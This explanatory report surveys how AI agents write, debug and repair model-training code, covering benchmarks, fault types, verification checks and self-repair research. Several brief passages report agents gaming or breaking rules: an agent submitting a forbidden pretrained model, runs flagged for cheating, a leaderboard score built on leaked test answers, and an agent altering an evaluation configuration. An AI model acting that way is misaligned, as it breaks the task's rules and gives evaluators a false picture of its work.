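Singularity-Bench has six tasks. Three involve training a model, and the others involve running finished models and building scaffolds. For each training task, the agent gets a minimal codebase, no internet access, and 12 hours on four GB300s, which are newer and faster than the H100. Zhou and colleagues compare its result with that of an established recipe run by people on the same hardware for the same time.

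| Task | What the agent starts with | Human recipe | Claude Opus 5.5 | Agents that beat the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | nanoGPT, a basic training program, and 8 million web documents | 14.17 (lower is better) | 12.77 | 4 of 11 |
| Mid-training | Megatron-LM, a library for large training runs, and about 700 billion tokens of text | 17.5% | 31.9% | 3 of 11 |
| Reinforcement learning | A minimal framework and 655 programming tasks | 53.9% | 53.3% | 0 of 11 |

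**Pre-training.** The agent trains a language model from random weights and chooses its size, architecture, optimiser and numerical precision. The score is perplexity on 4,007 documents that the agent never sees:

perplexity = exp(L)

where L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12.77 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12.77 equally likely tokens each time.

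The main choice is between a larger model and more training data, because both use up the same 12 hours. The human recipe, from the open model OLMo 2, produced a model with 1.48 billion weights trained on 31.4 billion tokens. The three best agents trained slightly smaller models on 16.6 to 21.6 billion tokens and still got lower perplexity, so their models must have learned more from each token. However, the OLMo 2 recipe was designed for much longer runs. A person with 12 hours to tune a model for this exact test might well have beaten the recipe too.

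**Mid-training** is a stage between pre-training and post-training. The agent continues training a small Llama model on text of its choice, and the researchers then put the result through a fixed five-hour round of reinforcement learning. Only the score after that round counts. The agent doesn't know which problems the later round will use or which tests will follow, so it has to find a good mix of data by running its own experiments, which take time away from the main run.

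Claude Opus 5.5 took 97% of the tokens in its mix from worked chains of reasoning and nearly doubled the human recipe's score. Most agents did much worse. Five of the eleven scored below a naive mix with equal shares of all 15 datasets, and four of those five would have produced a better model by skipping mid-training. Their programs ran and saved a checkpoint that loaded, so they would have passed a benchmark that only checked for a finished model.

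**Reinforcement learning.** Here the model learns from the results of its own attempts, with no example answers to copy. The agent must turn a base model into a coding agent that works in a terminal. Its pipeline has to let the model issue commands, run them in a sandbox, return the output, score the finished attempt with supplied tests and update the weights. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

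Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

and the update makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely.

Such a pipeline is harder to build than one for fine-tuning, because the model has to generate its own training data as it learns. Each attempt can involve dozens of commands, and the GPUs that generate attempts must keep receiving the latest weights from the ones that train. The number of updates that fit into 12 hours depends largely on how the agent divides the four GPUs between the two jobs. The rules ban supervised fine-tuning, which was the main method every agent used in PostTrainBench.

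No agent beat Miles, the human-built system, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had scores that were not statistically significantly different from its score. Seven of the other eight agents scored between 39% and 44%, and the eighth scored 18%. Agent² RL-Bench also tests whether agents can build reinforcement-learning pipelines.

Only one of 33 submissions across the three training tasks failed outright. Agents in late 2026 nearly always get a pipeline to run, and differ mostly in how good the resulting model is. Small differences in score mean little because Zhou and colleagues ran each agent only once on each task, using about 350 GPU-hours per agent. GPT-6.1 Sol's win on mid-training, by 17.8% to 17.5%, could disappear in a second run.

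### When the starting code already works

The nanoGPT program in the pre-training task can already train a model, so an agent starts by editing existing code, even if it ends up replacing most of the file. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tests editing more directly. The name stands for one graphics card and seven research challenges, which include language modelling, image classification, forecasting and prediction from tables.

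Each challenge comes with a working baseline training script. People also wrote the code that prepares the data and scores the model, but the agent can modify only the training code. It has 40 to 120 minutes on one GPU, with no internet access and, on all but one of the challenges, no pretrained weights.

1GC-7RC gives agents a program that already trains a model. They don't have to work out how to load the data or what format the evaluator expects, which is where the run on HumanEval got stuck. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can improve an existing training program.

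### Known recipes

Other projects start from scratch at a larger scale. PreTrainBench, from late 2026, gives agents 16 H100s and 24 hours to train models from random weights. A Chinese news report, *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026), describes a much longer effort by Mirendil, a Silicon Valley start-up. One researcher and a group of agents began with an empty code repository and general-purpose libraries such as PyTorch. In three and a half months, with less than $10 million of computing, they trained a base model for code. On seven repositories that were not in its training data, the model ranked second to Kimi K3 among the models compared.

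According to Mirendil, agents did more than 99% of the coding, experiments and debugging. The researcher set the direction, checked results and stepped in at important moments. This is strong evidence that agents can write a large training system, but not that they could have run the project alone. Mirendil does not describe the project as fully autonomous.

One objection to all these results is that agents may only be repeating published recipes, and this is partly true. Rank and colleagues think agents find supervised fine-tuning easy partly because the web, and therefore their training data, is full of examples. The few agents that added reinforcement learning used it as a second stage after fine-tuning, as the developers of DeepSeek-R1 had done. Singularity-Bench cuts off internet access so that agents can't look up a recipe, but they can still use one they remember from training.

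Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. Weaker agents were presumably trained on many of the same papers and tutorials, and several of them still made their model worse during mid-training. Claude Opus 5.5 also beat a published recipe by a wide margin on that task, which it could not have done by copying that recipe. It may have combined other known techniques, but it had to choose the right ones and make them work together on unfamiliar hardware within a deadline.

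An engineer who builds a pipeline from a textbook method has still written the pipeline, and the same standard seems fair for an agent. The objection about reuse matters far more if the question is whether agents can invent better ways to train models. The early negative result that Owen reports from InnovationEval is more relevant to that question than any of these scores.

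## What goes wrong in the training code?

Faults in training code range from crashes in the first second to mistakes that nobody notices until users find that the finished model performs poorly. The way a fault appears determines what information the agent has for debugging and how much GPU time it has already lost. The table gives an example of each kind of fault from the arithmetic task.

| Kind of failure | What the agent sees | Example |
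|---|---|---|
| Code that will not run | An error within seconds or minutes | The labels are longer than the text they belong to |
| Late crash or timeout | A healthy run that stops partway | One very long problem needs more memory than the GPU has |
| No usable model | A finished run, then an evaluation error or gibberish | `evaluate.py` can't open the checkpoint |
| Silent error | A finished run and a plausible score | The loss counts the questions as well as the solutions |

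### Code that will not run

Training code passes data in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with set dimensions. A batch of 32 examples, each 512 tokens long, is a 32 × 512 tensor, and its labels must have the same shape. Python doesn't check this in advance. The program starts, loads the model, and crashes when the first batch reaches a line where the shapes don't match.

*Deep-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of deep-learning code that language models write on request, counts the faults in that code and reports no syntax errors. In the largest group, with 120 faults, the code did something other than what the prompt asked, and 45 of those faults were mismatched shapes or dimensions. Another 33 were missed edge cases. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, and an agent that runs its own code sees a shape error immediately. The counts are therefore a better guide to which mistakes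 models tend to make than to how many remain in a finished script.

Agents also make mistakes specific to training language models. Yu and colleagues found that when agents worked from a bare command line, their programs often crashed while loading data because of wrong chat templates or errors in packing, which joins short examples into one long sequence to save computation. With the ready-made interfaces that Yu and colleagues built, about 7% of training commands still failed.

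Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 runs from PostTrainBench and counted a training experiment only if a command began to update the weights. About a third of the runs (438) had no training experiments, and the other 900 had 5,111 in total. Broken code is only one possible reason that a run had none, since an agent can also give up early or spend its time on data.

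### Late crashes and timeouts

A GPU has to hold the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. With Adam, the most common optimiser, these usually take about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 4 billion weights needs about 64 GB of an H100's 80 GB. The rest has to hold the activations, which are intermediate results kept for computing the gradients. Activations grow with the batch size and the length of the text, so a run can go well for hours and then run out of memory and crash on a batch with one unusually long example. Agents often save memory by using LoRA instead of training every weight. In over half of its PostTrainBench scripts, Kimi K2.5 also compressed the original weights to 4 bits each.

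Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, trace one out-of-memory failure in detail. Plumbline is Amazon's system for checking training code. A coding agent operates it, while a person approves the agent's plans and confirms each problem. In this case the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash had trained normally on rows of a few hundred tokens, but with rows of up to 4,914 tokens it crashed while computing its first gradient. The log showed that GPUs had each requested hundreds of gigabytes in one go, without naming the operation responsible. The agent reproduced the crash on a single machine in about three minutes and found the cause in the framework's attention code. For b rows of L tokens, each with n stored entries to attend to, the code allocated an array of

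(b · L) × (b · n) × 512

numbers. Because b appears twice, four rows need sixteen times as much memory as one. The formula matched all 16 memory requests in the logs exactly.

Memory failures are common outside agents' work too. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of open-source language models, lists memory as the second most common cause of crashes. Of the 79 memory failures, 54 happened because the GPU ran out of memory.

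A timeout can stop a program that has no bugs. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than half of its ten hours on HumanEval to a run that was far too long. Late failures use a disproportionate amount of computing. Wen and colleagues cite a study of a Microsoft platform in which failures during evaluation were 24% of the sampled program failures but used 81% of the GPU time.

### Runs that leave no usable model

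Sometimes training ends without leaving any files that other software can use. This happened to the HumanEval agent, whose checkpoint lacked a settings file. Rank and colleagues also had to warn Claude Code about background jobs. It can start training in the background and may rely on the job continuing after its last message. In the benchmark the job doesn't continue, so the agent would leave behind a half-trained model or none.

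Other checkpoints load but produce gibberish. GPT-5.1 Codex Max spent about five hours of a creative-writing run on models whose output was garbled. After all its attempts with one base model produced "garbage output", Kimi K2.5 instead submitted an instruction-tuned model from the base model's maker, which the rules forbid.

A single bad number can spread through a model and ruin it. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (Ding and Zhan, 2026) describes a run in which a gradient became infinite. The infinity turned into NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. The program kept training. Checking that the loss is finite catches this, but someone has to add the check to the code.

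Weaker agents seem to have often ended up without a usable model. GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored exactly the same as the untouched base models on five of PostTrainBench's seven tests, which would be unlikely if those scores came from models the agents had trained. Failed training may not explain all of these matches, because runs flagged for cheating also receive the base model's score.

### Silent errors

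A silent error lets training finish, often with a falling loss, but produces a wrong or worse model. No general test can find all such errors because, as *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains, the correct result depends on the function, its input and the surrounding code. Unlike a crash, which is a bad sign in any program, a loss of 1.3 may be right in one run and wrong in another.

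Ding and Zhan give a precise definition for the worst cases. Let T mean that the run started, kept going, and had a finite loss and bounded gradients. Let E mean that the trained model beats the base model on unseen examples, by more than chance and by a margin fixed in advance (6 to 8 percentage points, depending on the task). A run "trains but does not learn" if

T and not E

The definition misses milder faults. A model that gains 20 points when correct code would have given it 40 still passes.

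Watching the loss more closely helps only with severe errors. Ding and Zhan deliberately spoiled the training labels for several models and compared the training loss with the loss on 64 examples they knew to be good. A widening gap between the two suggests that the model is learning something other than the task. This check detected the problem in 11 of 12 runs with systematically wrong labels, typically at step 250 of 300. In 11 other runs, merely noisy labels had stopped the model from learning, and only a test on unseen examples revealed the failure.

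Reinforcement learning leaves more room for silent errors, because the model produces its own training data. If the code never sends the updated weights to the GPUs that generate attempts, the model keeps learning from its original version's attempts, and nothing crashes. The code might also drop tool outputs from the training text. Suppose the model lists a folder, sees a file called `parser.py` and opens it. Without the listing, the training text shows the model opening a file for no visible reason, which teaches it to guess.

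Some silent errors make a model look better than it is, like the leaks of future tokens in some of the AI Scientist's experiments. To catch such leaks, Zhou and colleagues also have each model in their pre-training task write the last words of 500 passages. The next token doesn't exist yet when a model is writing, so a model that relied on leaked tokens fails. They disqualify any submission that gets none of the passages right.

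### Chat templates and loss masks

A chat template turns a conversation into a single string, with markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. Model families use different markers. If the training code uses one template and the evaluation software uses another, the model is tested in a format it wasn't trained on. The mismatch doesn't cause a crash, because the markers are tokens like any others, and the loss still falls as the model gets better at the wrong format.

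Rank and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini 3 Pro trained SmolLM3-3B with the ChatML template, although the evaluation script always applied a different template to that model. The agent noticed the mismatch only after training. It then edited the model's configuration so that the script would treat SmolLM3-3B as a Qwen model and use another template, and mentioned this in its final message. If the agent had missed the mismatch, the score would have understated what the model had learned.

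The loss mask marks which tokens the loss should count. It gets complicated once a model uses tools, because a conversation then mixes text that the model wrote with text that it only read. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, lists what each mistake does to the model:

| Part of the conversation | Should the loss count it? | What happens if the mask is wrong |
|---|---|---|
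| User and system messages | No | The model imitates the prompt instead of acting on it |
| The model's tool calls | Yes | It never learns how to write a call |
| Results from tools | No | It makes up results instead of waiting for them |

A mask can also be wrong by a single token. In one mask that Wen and colleagues checked for GLM-5.3-Flash, the end-of-reply marker didn't count towards the loss, so training gave the model no practice in ending its answers. *What Broke & Why* reports that in Qwen3.5, one piece of template syntax determines whether the markers that the mask relies on appear.

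The damage varies a lot between tasks. When Ding and Zhan left out the mask on a task with very short answers, sorting bank customers' questions by topic, Qwen3-8B's accuracy barely changed, from 78.4% with the mask to 76.7% without it. In another test, they planted scrambled targets that only a correct mask would neutralise. Both runs trained to completion, but the model's score rose by 0.45 with the correct mask and fell by 0.49 without it.

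An agent can get the loss mask wrong by accepting a default. By default, Ding and Zhan's platform counts the whole text in the loss, as mainstream fine-tuning tools do. When the request was clear, the agents they tested asked for a mask. When it was deliberately vague, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini left the mask out in all five runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in two of five. Engineers working with an AI assistant made the same error in one of five.

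Four newer agents, including Claude Opus 5, did better. In 38 full projects, none delivered a model that had failed to learn. But the agents only planned the training, which the platform's own code carried out. The result is good evidence that current agents can specify a sound run, but it doesn't show whether the training code they write themselves has faults.

### Checkpoint conversion and resuming

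Two programs can store the same weights under different names, in a different order or in a different number format, so training code often has to convert a checkpoint when it loads the model and again when it exports the result. In Singularity-Bench's mid-training task, agents have to write the conversion code themselves, because they get the Megatron-LM library without a converter for Hugging Face's format.

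One of the conversion faults in *Plumbline* affected gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that contains 32 sub-networks called experts. The loading code swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in every expert. The matrices are square, so swapping didn't change their shape and the program accepted them. Training began at a loss of 17.08, when a correct load gives 1.48. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 200,000 possible tokens would give about 12.2, so the damaged model was much worse than random. The loss then fell steadily and the run passed every check for stable training, although anyone who knew the correct starting loss could have spotted the fault at the first step.

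Resuming after a crash carries a similar risk, because the program must restore the state of the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data as well as the weights. For GLM-5.3-Flash, one framework failed to restore the optimiser's step count. The loss of the resumed run then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, which is easy to miss on an ordinary loss curve. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%.

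### Loss normalisation and lost updates

A GPU often can't hold a full batch at once. The code then processes several smaller batches, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. It has to combine the losses correctly, and the obvious way is wrong. Suppose one small batch has 10 scored tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90 with a mean loss of 1.0. The true mean over all 100 tokens is

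(10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.10

but averaging the two means gives

(2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.50

```python
loss = sum(batch_means) / len(batch_means)      # wrong: 1.50
loss = sum(batch_totals) / sum(scored_tokens)   # right: 1.10
```

With the wrong version, the short batch makes up half of the average although it has only a tenth of the tokens. Each of its tokens counts five times as much as it should, and nine times as much as a token in the long batch. The arithmetic model would learn more from problems with short solutions and less from those with long ones, which are probably harder. The loss would still fall, and a test on batches of equal size would not reveal the fault, because the two formulas then agree. The same mistake can happen when several GPUs each average their own share of a batch.

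Updates can also disappear through rounding. Many programs store weights in bf16, a compact format with only two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so if an update changes such a weight by 0.000005, the result rounds back to the old value. Wen and colleagues measured this with a learning rate of 0.000005. Of the sampled weights that a step should have changed, 92% stayed the same, while the loss looked normal. The usual fix is to keep a second copy of the weights in a more precise format and apply the updates to that copy.

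### How Plumbline finds silent errors

Plumbline compares each part of a run with a reference that the code under test did not produce. Several of the checks are simple:

- For the data, it builds every training row a second time with the model's official template and tokenizer. The tokens and the mask must match exactly.
- Before loading a checkpoint, it fills every weight with NaN, so any weight that the loading code skips stands out.
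- To test the export, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero. That changes nothing, so the exported weights must equal the originals bit for bit.
- It recomputes the loss and the weight update at higher precision, which exposes wrong normalisation and lost updates.

Gradients need some tolerance, because rounding makes them differ slightly between correct programs. Plumbline computes a gradient g with the framework and a gradient g_ref with the model's own published code, and measures the relative error

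s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

separately for each type of layer. A layer fails if s is more than four times the error that rounding and repeated runs produce by themselves. In one framework, some weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their proper gradient when the model ran across eight GPUs, because the code added up the same results twice. For those weights alone, s would be 7. Other cases are closer. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, sound code reached 3.44 times the noise and the mildest known fault that failed was at 4.35, so the limit of four has little room on either side.

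In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues ran the checks on 13 combinations of three training frameworks and five newly released models. They found 61 problems, 32 of which were silent.

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| A layer breaks when the code splits it across GPUs, packs examples together or uses another low-level routine | 14 | 6 |
| Tokens or loss masks differ from the official release | 12 | 11 |
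| Conversion alters the checkpoint | 10 | 5 |
| Training fails at particular text lengths | 9 | 1 |
| Optimiser updates get lost or go wrong | 7 | 4 |
| A resumed run differs from the saved one | 5 | 5 |
| Jobs on several machines hang or don't start | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **61** | **32** |

Complete training runs were a poor way to find the silent problems. They were the first to reveal 21 of the 61 problems, but only one of those 21 was silent. At least 16 silent problems were in runs that passed every check on the run as a whole. Checks on individual parts were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems.

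The total is slightly higher than the number of separate mistakes, because a fault that appears in two frameworks can count twice. The problems were also found in models so new that few people had trained them yet, and 28 were in parts specific to those models. An older model in the same frameworks would presumably have fewer problems.

Most of this code comes from public frameworks that engineering teams maintain and from the libraries those frameworks use, not from agents. The libraries contained 27 of the 61 causes. gpt-oss-20b loaded with swapped matrices in Miles, one of the three frameworks. Miles also ran the human recipe that no agent beat in Singularity-Bench. Prewritten scripts can therefore have faults too. An agent that only launches `train.py` inherits every fault in the script and its libraries, and it can't look for them if it can't open the file. A widely used script does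 have one advantage over an agent's new one, because many people have already had the chance to find its faults.

The method works only where a trusted reference exists. Wen and colleagues could not check the gradients of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because the Hugging Face versions they tested did not implement the model. An agent that invents a new learning method, like the carry loss in the arithmetic example, has the same problem. It can still check its data, masks and checkpoints against a reference, but it has nothing to compare the new loss term with until someone writes a second, independent version.

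## When can an agent repair its own code?

An agent can repair a fault if it sees a sign of it, works out the cause and has time left to try a fix. Agents usually manage this when a short program crashes. With training code, the sign may appear hours later or not at all.

### The repair loop

In self-repair the agent runs its program, reads the error, forms a diagnosis, patches the code and runs it again. Suppose the agent in the arithmetic example has written its own loss computation, and the first run stops after 40 seconds with this message:

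```
shape mismatch: predictions 32 × 511, labels 32 × 512
```

A batch has 32 examples of 512 tokens each. The model makes a prediction after every token, but nothing follows the last one, so the code rightly drops the last prediction. It should also have dropped the first label, because no prediction comes before the first token. Two patches would make the shapes match:

```python
labels = labels[:, 1:]     # drop the first label: correct
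labels = labels[:, :-1]    # drop the last label: runs, but wrong
```

With the second patch, the loss compares each prediction with the token the model has just read instead of the next one. The model learns to copy its input, so the loss falls almost to zero but the finished model is useless. Rerunning the code doesn't reveal the mistake, because it runs without crashing under either patch. An agent that patches the code without a correct diagnosis can therefore replace a crash with an error that produces no warning.

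### AIDE's search tree

AIDE, an agent from the company Weco AI, organises many such repairs into a search. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, define the goal as finding the program with the best score:

s* = argmax over s ∈ S of h(s)

Here h(s) is the score of program s, such as its accuracy on data held back from training. S contains every Python script the model might write, unlike AutoML's list of settings.

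AIDE stores every program it tries in a tree and adds to the tree with three kinds of step:

- **Draft:** the model outlines a plan and writes a complete new program.
- **Debug:** the model receives a broken program with its error log and fixes it, keeping the overall approach.
- **Improve:** the model makes a single change to a working program, such as a different optimiser, so that a change in the score has only one likely cause.

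A short fixed rule chooses the step. With the five initial drafts used in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) and the debugging settings that *ConflictGuide* (2026) keeps from AIDE, it looks roughly like this:

```
if there are fewer than 5 drafts:
    draft a new program
otherwise, with probability 0.5, if a broken program
is still within 3 debugging steps:
    debug it
otherwise:
    improve the best working program
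```

AIDE writes another draft if no program works yet and none qualifies for debugging. After each run, a language model reads the output and reports whether the program failed and what it scored. AIDE keeps the next prompt short by summarizing earlier attempts in it.

In AIDE, the model writes all the training code, but an ordinary program decides whether the model drafts, debugs or improves a script, which script it works on, and when the search ends. According to *MLE-World* (2026), most later agents for machine-learning engineering build on AIDE.

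### AIDE's results on MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The agent gets the task description, the data and up to 24 hours on a machine with one GPU. It must write its own training code and submit a file of predictions. Its score is the share of competitions in which its predictions would have won at least a bronze medal. In a competition with 1,000 or more teams, that means finishing in the top 10%.

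| Scaffold | Model | Valid submissions | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 16.9% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 8.7% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3% | 0.8% |

With the same model, AIDE won about twice as many medals as OpenHands and over ten times as many as MLAB. Part of the reason is that the model couldn't stop early in AIDE, whose fixed rule kept prompting it for better programs until time ran out or it had written 500. Agents in the other two scaffolds often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although their prompts told them to use the full day. AIDE also had an advantage because it was designed for Kaggle, while the other two are general-purpose scaffolds.

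Chan and colleagues found that these agents did well when a standard approach was enough, but struggled to debug problems and recover from missteps. Some executed commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which ended the run. The agents rarely considered how long their code would take, and they didn't always use a supplied tool for checking whether a submission was valid.

Starting new searches helped more than giving one search more time. GPT-4o's medal rate in AIDE rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when each run got 100 hours instead of 24. Over six separate 24-hour runs, it won a medal at least once in 17.0% of competitions. This comparison somewhat favours the separate runs, because they take 144 hours altogether and reaching 17.0% in practice would require knowing which run to submit.

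Medal rates have since risen about fourfold. In April 2026 the top score on the leaderboard in OpenAI's *mle bench* repository was 77.8%, but the agent's developers said it had used leaked test answers. The best score from an agent not marked as having done so was 61.3%. In August 2026 *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reported 70.2% within 24 hours. OpenAI lists four competitions in which the supplied data reveals answers, and plans a corrected version of the benchmark.

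The rise in the medal rate is only weak evidence that agents have become better at repair. A better model also writes better first drafts and chooses methods more likely to win Kaggle competitions, and either improvement would raise the rate even if repair had not improved.

### When repair beats a fresh start

An agent with a broken program can fix it or write a new one. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p and a repair succeeds with probability q, and that one repair costs as much as c fresh attempts. If the agent spends the price of the repair on fresh attempts, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^c. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^c, so repair is the better choice when

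q > 1 − (1 − p)^c

With p = 0.3 and c = 2, two fresh attempts both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the repair has to succeed more than 51% of the time. The bar changes a great deal with p and c:

| Chance that a fresh attempt succeeds | Repair costs half as much | Repair costs the same | Repair costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 16% | 30% | 51% |
| 80% | 55% | 80% | 96% |

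Repair is most attractive when the task is hard and the fix is quick. Downloading the missing settings file in the HumanEval run took almost no time, while a fresh attempt would have meant training again. If a repair takes a hundredth as long as a fresh attempt, and a fresh attempt has a 30% chance of success, the repair is worth trying even with a 0.4% chance of success.

The formula assumes that the first failure gives no information about the task, which is rarely true. If fresh attempts succeed 60% of the time on half of all tasks and never on the other half, p averages 0.3. After one failure, there is a 71% chance that the task is one where fresh attempts never succeed. Two more fresh attempts then have a 24% chance of success, rather than the 51% implied by p = 0.3. Repair can therefore be the better choice at a lower q, but q is also likely to be lower on tasks where the first attempt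 failed. Both p and q should be estimated on tasks that the agent has already failed once.

### Diagnosis as the bottleneck

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing failed programs with writing fresh ones, given the same total number of attempts. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama on short Python problems with a full set of tests. After a failure, the model received the error or a failing test, explained what was wrong and wrote a new version. Each repaired program counted as one attempt, as did each fresh one.

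How GPT-4 divided its budget between first drafts and repairs mattered more than whether it repaired at all. On the harder problem set, it solved 5% more problems with ten first drafts and one repair each than with 20 fresh attempts. With two first drafts and ten repairs each, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 fresh attempts. More drafts make it more likely that one is close to correct. The gains from repair were also larger on harder problems. GPT-3.5 gained up to 34% over fresh attempts on competition-level problems, although its gains over the whole set were marginal.

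Olausson and colleagues suspected that poor diagnosis was limiting the models' repairs, so they changed only who explained the faults. When a stronger model wrote the explanations, the weaker model did better at every budget than it did by using its own explanations or by writing new programs from scratch. They also asked 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 incorrect programs written by GPT-4, then had GPT-4 repair the programs using either its own explanations or the programmers'.

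| Problem difficulty | Repairs that passed with GPT-4's explanation | Repairs that passed with a person's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| **All** | **33.3%** | **52.6%** |

GPT-4 wrote the code in both columns, so the difference comes from the diagnosis. Of its 80 explanations, 32 were plainly wrong, compared with seven of the programmers' 80. GPT-4 never expressed doubt, but the programmers sometimes did. If p were 0.3 and a repair took the place of two fresh attempts, repairs based on GPT-4's own diagnoses would fall well short of the 51% success rate needed to match them, while repairs based on the programmers' diagnoses would just exceed it.

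These models are now more than three years old, and current ones diagnose short programs far better. The experiment is still useful because it separates finding a fault from writing the fix. An agent may be able to write a correct loss mask but fail to identify the mask as a possible cause when the trained model performs badly.

### How repair fades over repeated attempts

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how much each further repair attempt adds. They fitted an exponential curve to the results of 18 models on HumanEval:

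E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

E(t) is the effectiveness of repair attempt t, and λ is the rate at which it falls, so effectiveness halves every ln 2 / λ attempts. For Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, λ was 0.77, so effectiveness halved about every 0.9 attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, so it halved about every 1.5 attempts. Most models lost 60–80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

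Some of this decline would happen even if the model debugged equally well every time, because the easy faults get fixed first and later attempts face harder ones. But a second experiment suggests that leaving failed attempts in the prompt also makes later repairs less successful. Adnan and Kuhn kept the total at six attempts but cleared the conversation partway through, giving the model only the original problem. When they did this at the point where the curve had fallen by 80%, all nine models scored higher than with continuous repair. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 81.7%, while some of the others gained less than a percentage point.

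The restart times were based on curves from the same HumanEval problems used in the test, so they may suit HumanEval better than other tasks. Most of the models were also small or old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest, solved every problem within about two attempts, so there was no decline to measure. The result supports limiting repeated repairs, as AIDE does with its three-step cap, more than it supports any exact limit.

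An agent's own failed draft may rest on a wrong idea, in which case starting over is more useful. In CORE-Bench, agents that made targeted fixes did much better than those that rewrote the paper's code, but that code had already worked on another machine, so usually only the software environment needed fixing.

### Does running the code help?

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much repair depends on running code. They used 200 tasks from SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported bugs in real Python projects. The agent could execute tests freely in some runs, while in others the prompt forbade it and the project's libraries weren't installed, so the agent had to work mostly by reading the source.

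Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 65.5% of the bugs with code execution and 63.5% without it. Codex, running GPT-5.2, fixed 74.0% with execution and 73.5% without it. The average difference between the two conditions was 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Without execution, Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens and took about half the time.

One reason is that the agents rarely needed feedback to find the fault. On bugs they fixed both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either condition, and they often stopped after a single edit. Another reason is that the tests they ran were poor at exposing bad patches. Lin and colleagues looked at cases where an agent tested its patch but failed to fix the bug with or without execution. Claude Code's own tests had passed at least once in 81% of those cases, and Codex's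 in all of them. An agent that misunderstands a bug may write a test based on the same misunderstanding.

The study doesn't show that execution is useless, even for this kind of bug. Only one of six comparisons was precise enough to establish near-equivalence, a gap of less than five points. When the researchers blocked test commands outright for Claude Code on half the tasks, the gap was four points.

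The finding probably doesn't apply well to training code. A SWE-bench task comes with a description of the bug, and the cause is usually visible in the source. In training code, whether a batch fits in memory or a learning rate makes the loss blow up also depends on the data and the hardware. An agent can estimate these things, but it usually has to run the program to find out. Misleading self-tests are just as much of a problem in training code. An agent that wrongly believes its loss should include the questions will also write a check that the wrong mask passes.

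### Why training code is harder to repair

A HumanEval program runs in seconds, so a model can make six attempts in minutes. But an agent with ten hours and a three-hour training run gets only three attempts. Agents can save time by testing on a small sample first, but some faults appear only at full scale. *ScienceFlow* also notes that research directions often use a lot of time and computing before their flaws show.

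The system saves the agent's whole workspace at each result, including code, checkpoints and processed data, so the agent can go back to it. This lowers c in the inequality, because the agent doesn't have to rebuild everything that came before the fault. When its prompt fills up or it stops issuing commands, the model chooses a saved state to continue from and decides whether to extend that line of work or try another. Unlike in AIDE, the model makes this choice itself.

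Scores are also noisy. If a model answers 40% of 150 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 150) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. Suppose a patch really adds 3 points, and the agent tests the old and new models on separate sets of 150 questions. The better model will score lower about 30% of the time, and the agent will then throw away a good fix. Using the same questions for both reduces this error, but training the same program twice can also give different scores.

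Noise in the scores matters more when an agent picks the highest-scoring of many programs. If 20 equally good models had scores with independent errors of 4 points, the top score would on average be 7 or 8 points too high. AIDE picks its final program this way, and at every improve step it also builds on the highest-scoring program so far.

Silent errors are the hardest to repair because they give the agent no error message to start from. AIDE debugs a program only after a run visibly fails. A program that trains on the wrong tokens but still gets a plausible score counts as working, so AIDE may try to improve it by changing the optimiser. If a program accidentally leaks the answers into its training data, its high validation score leads AIDE to choose it over correct programs as the starting point for further improvements. An agent can start repairing such errors only if a separate check,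 such as Plumbline's, turns them into visible failures.

### LinkedIn's production system

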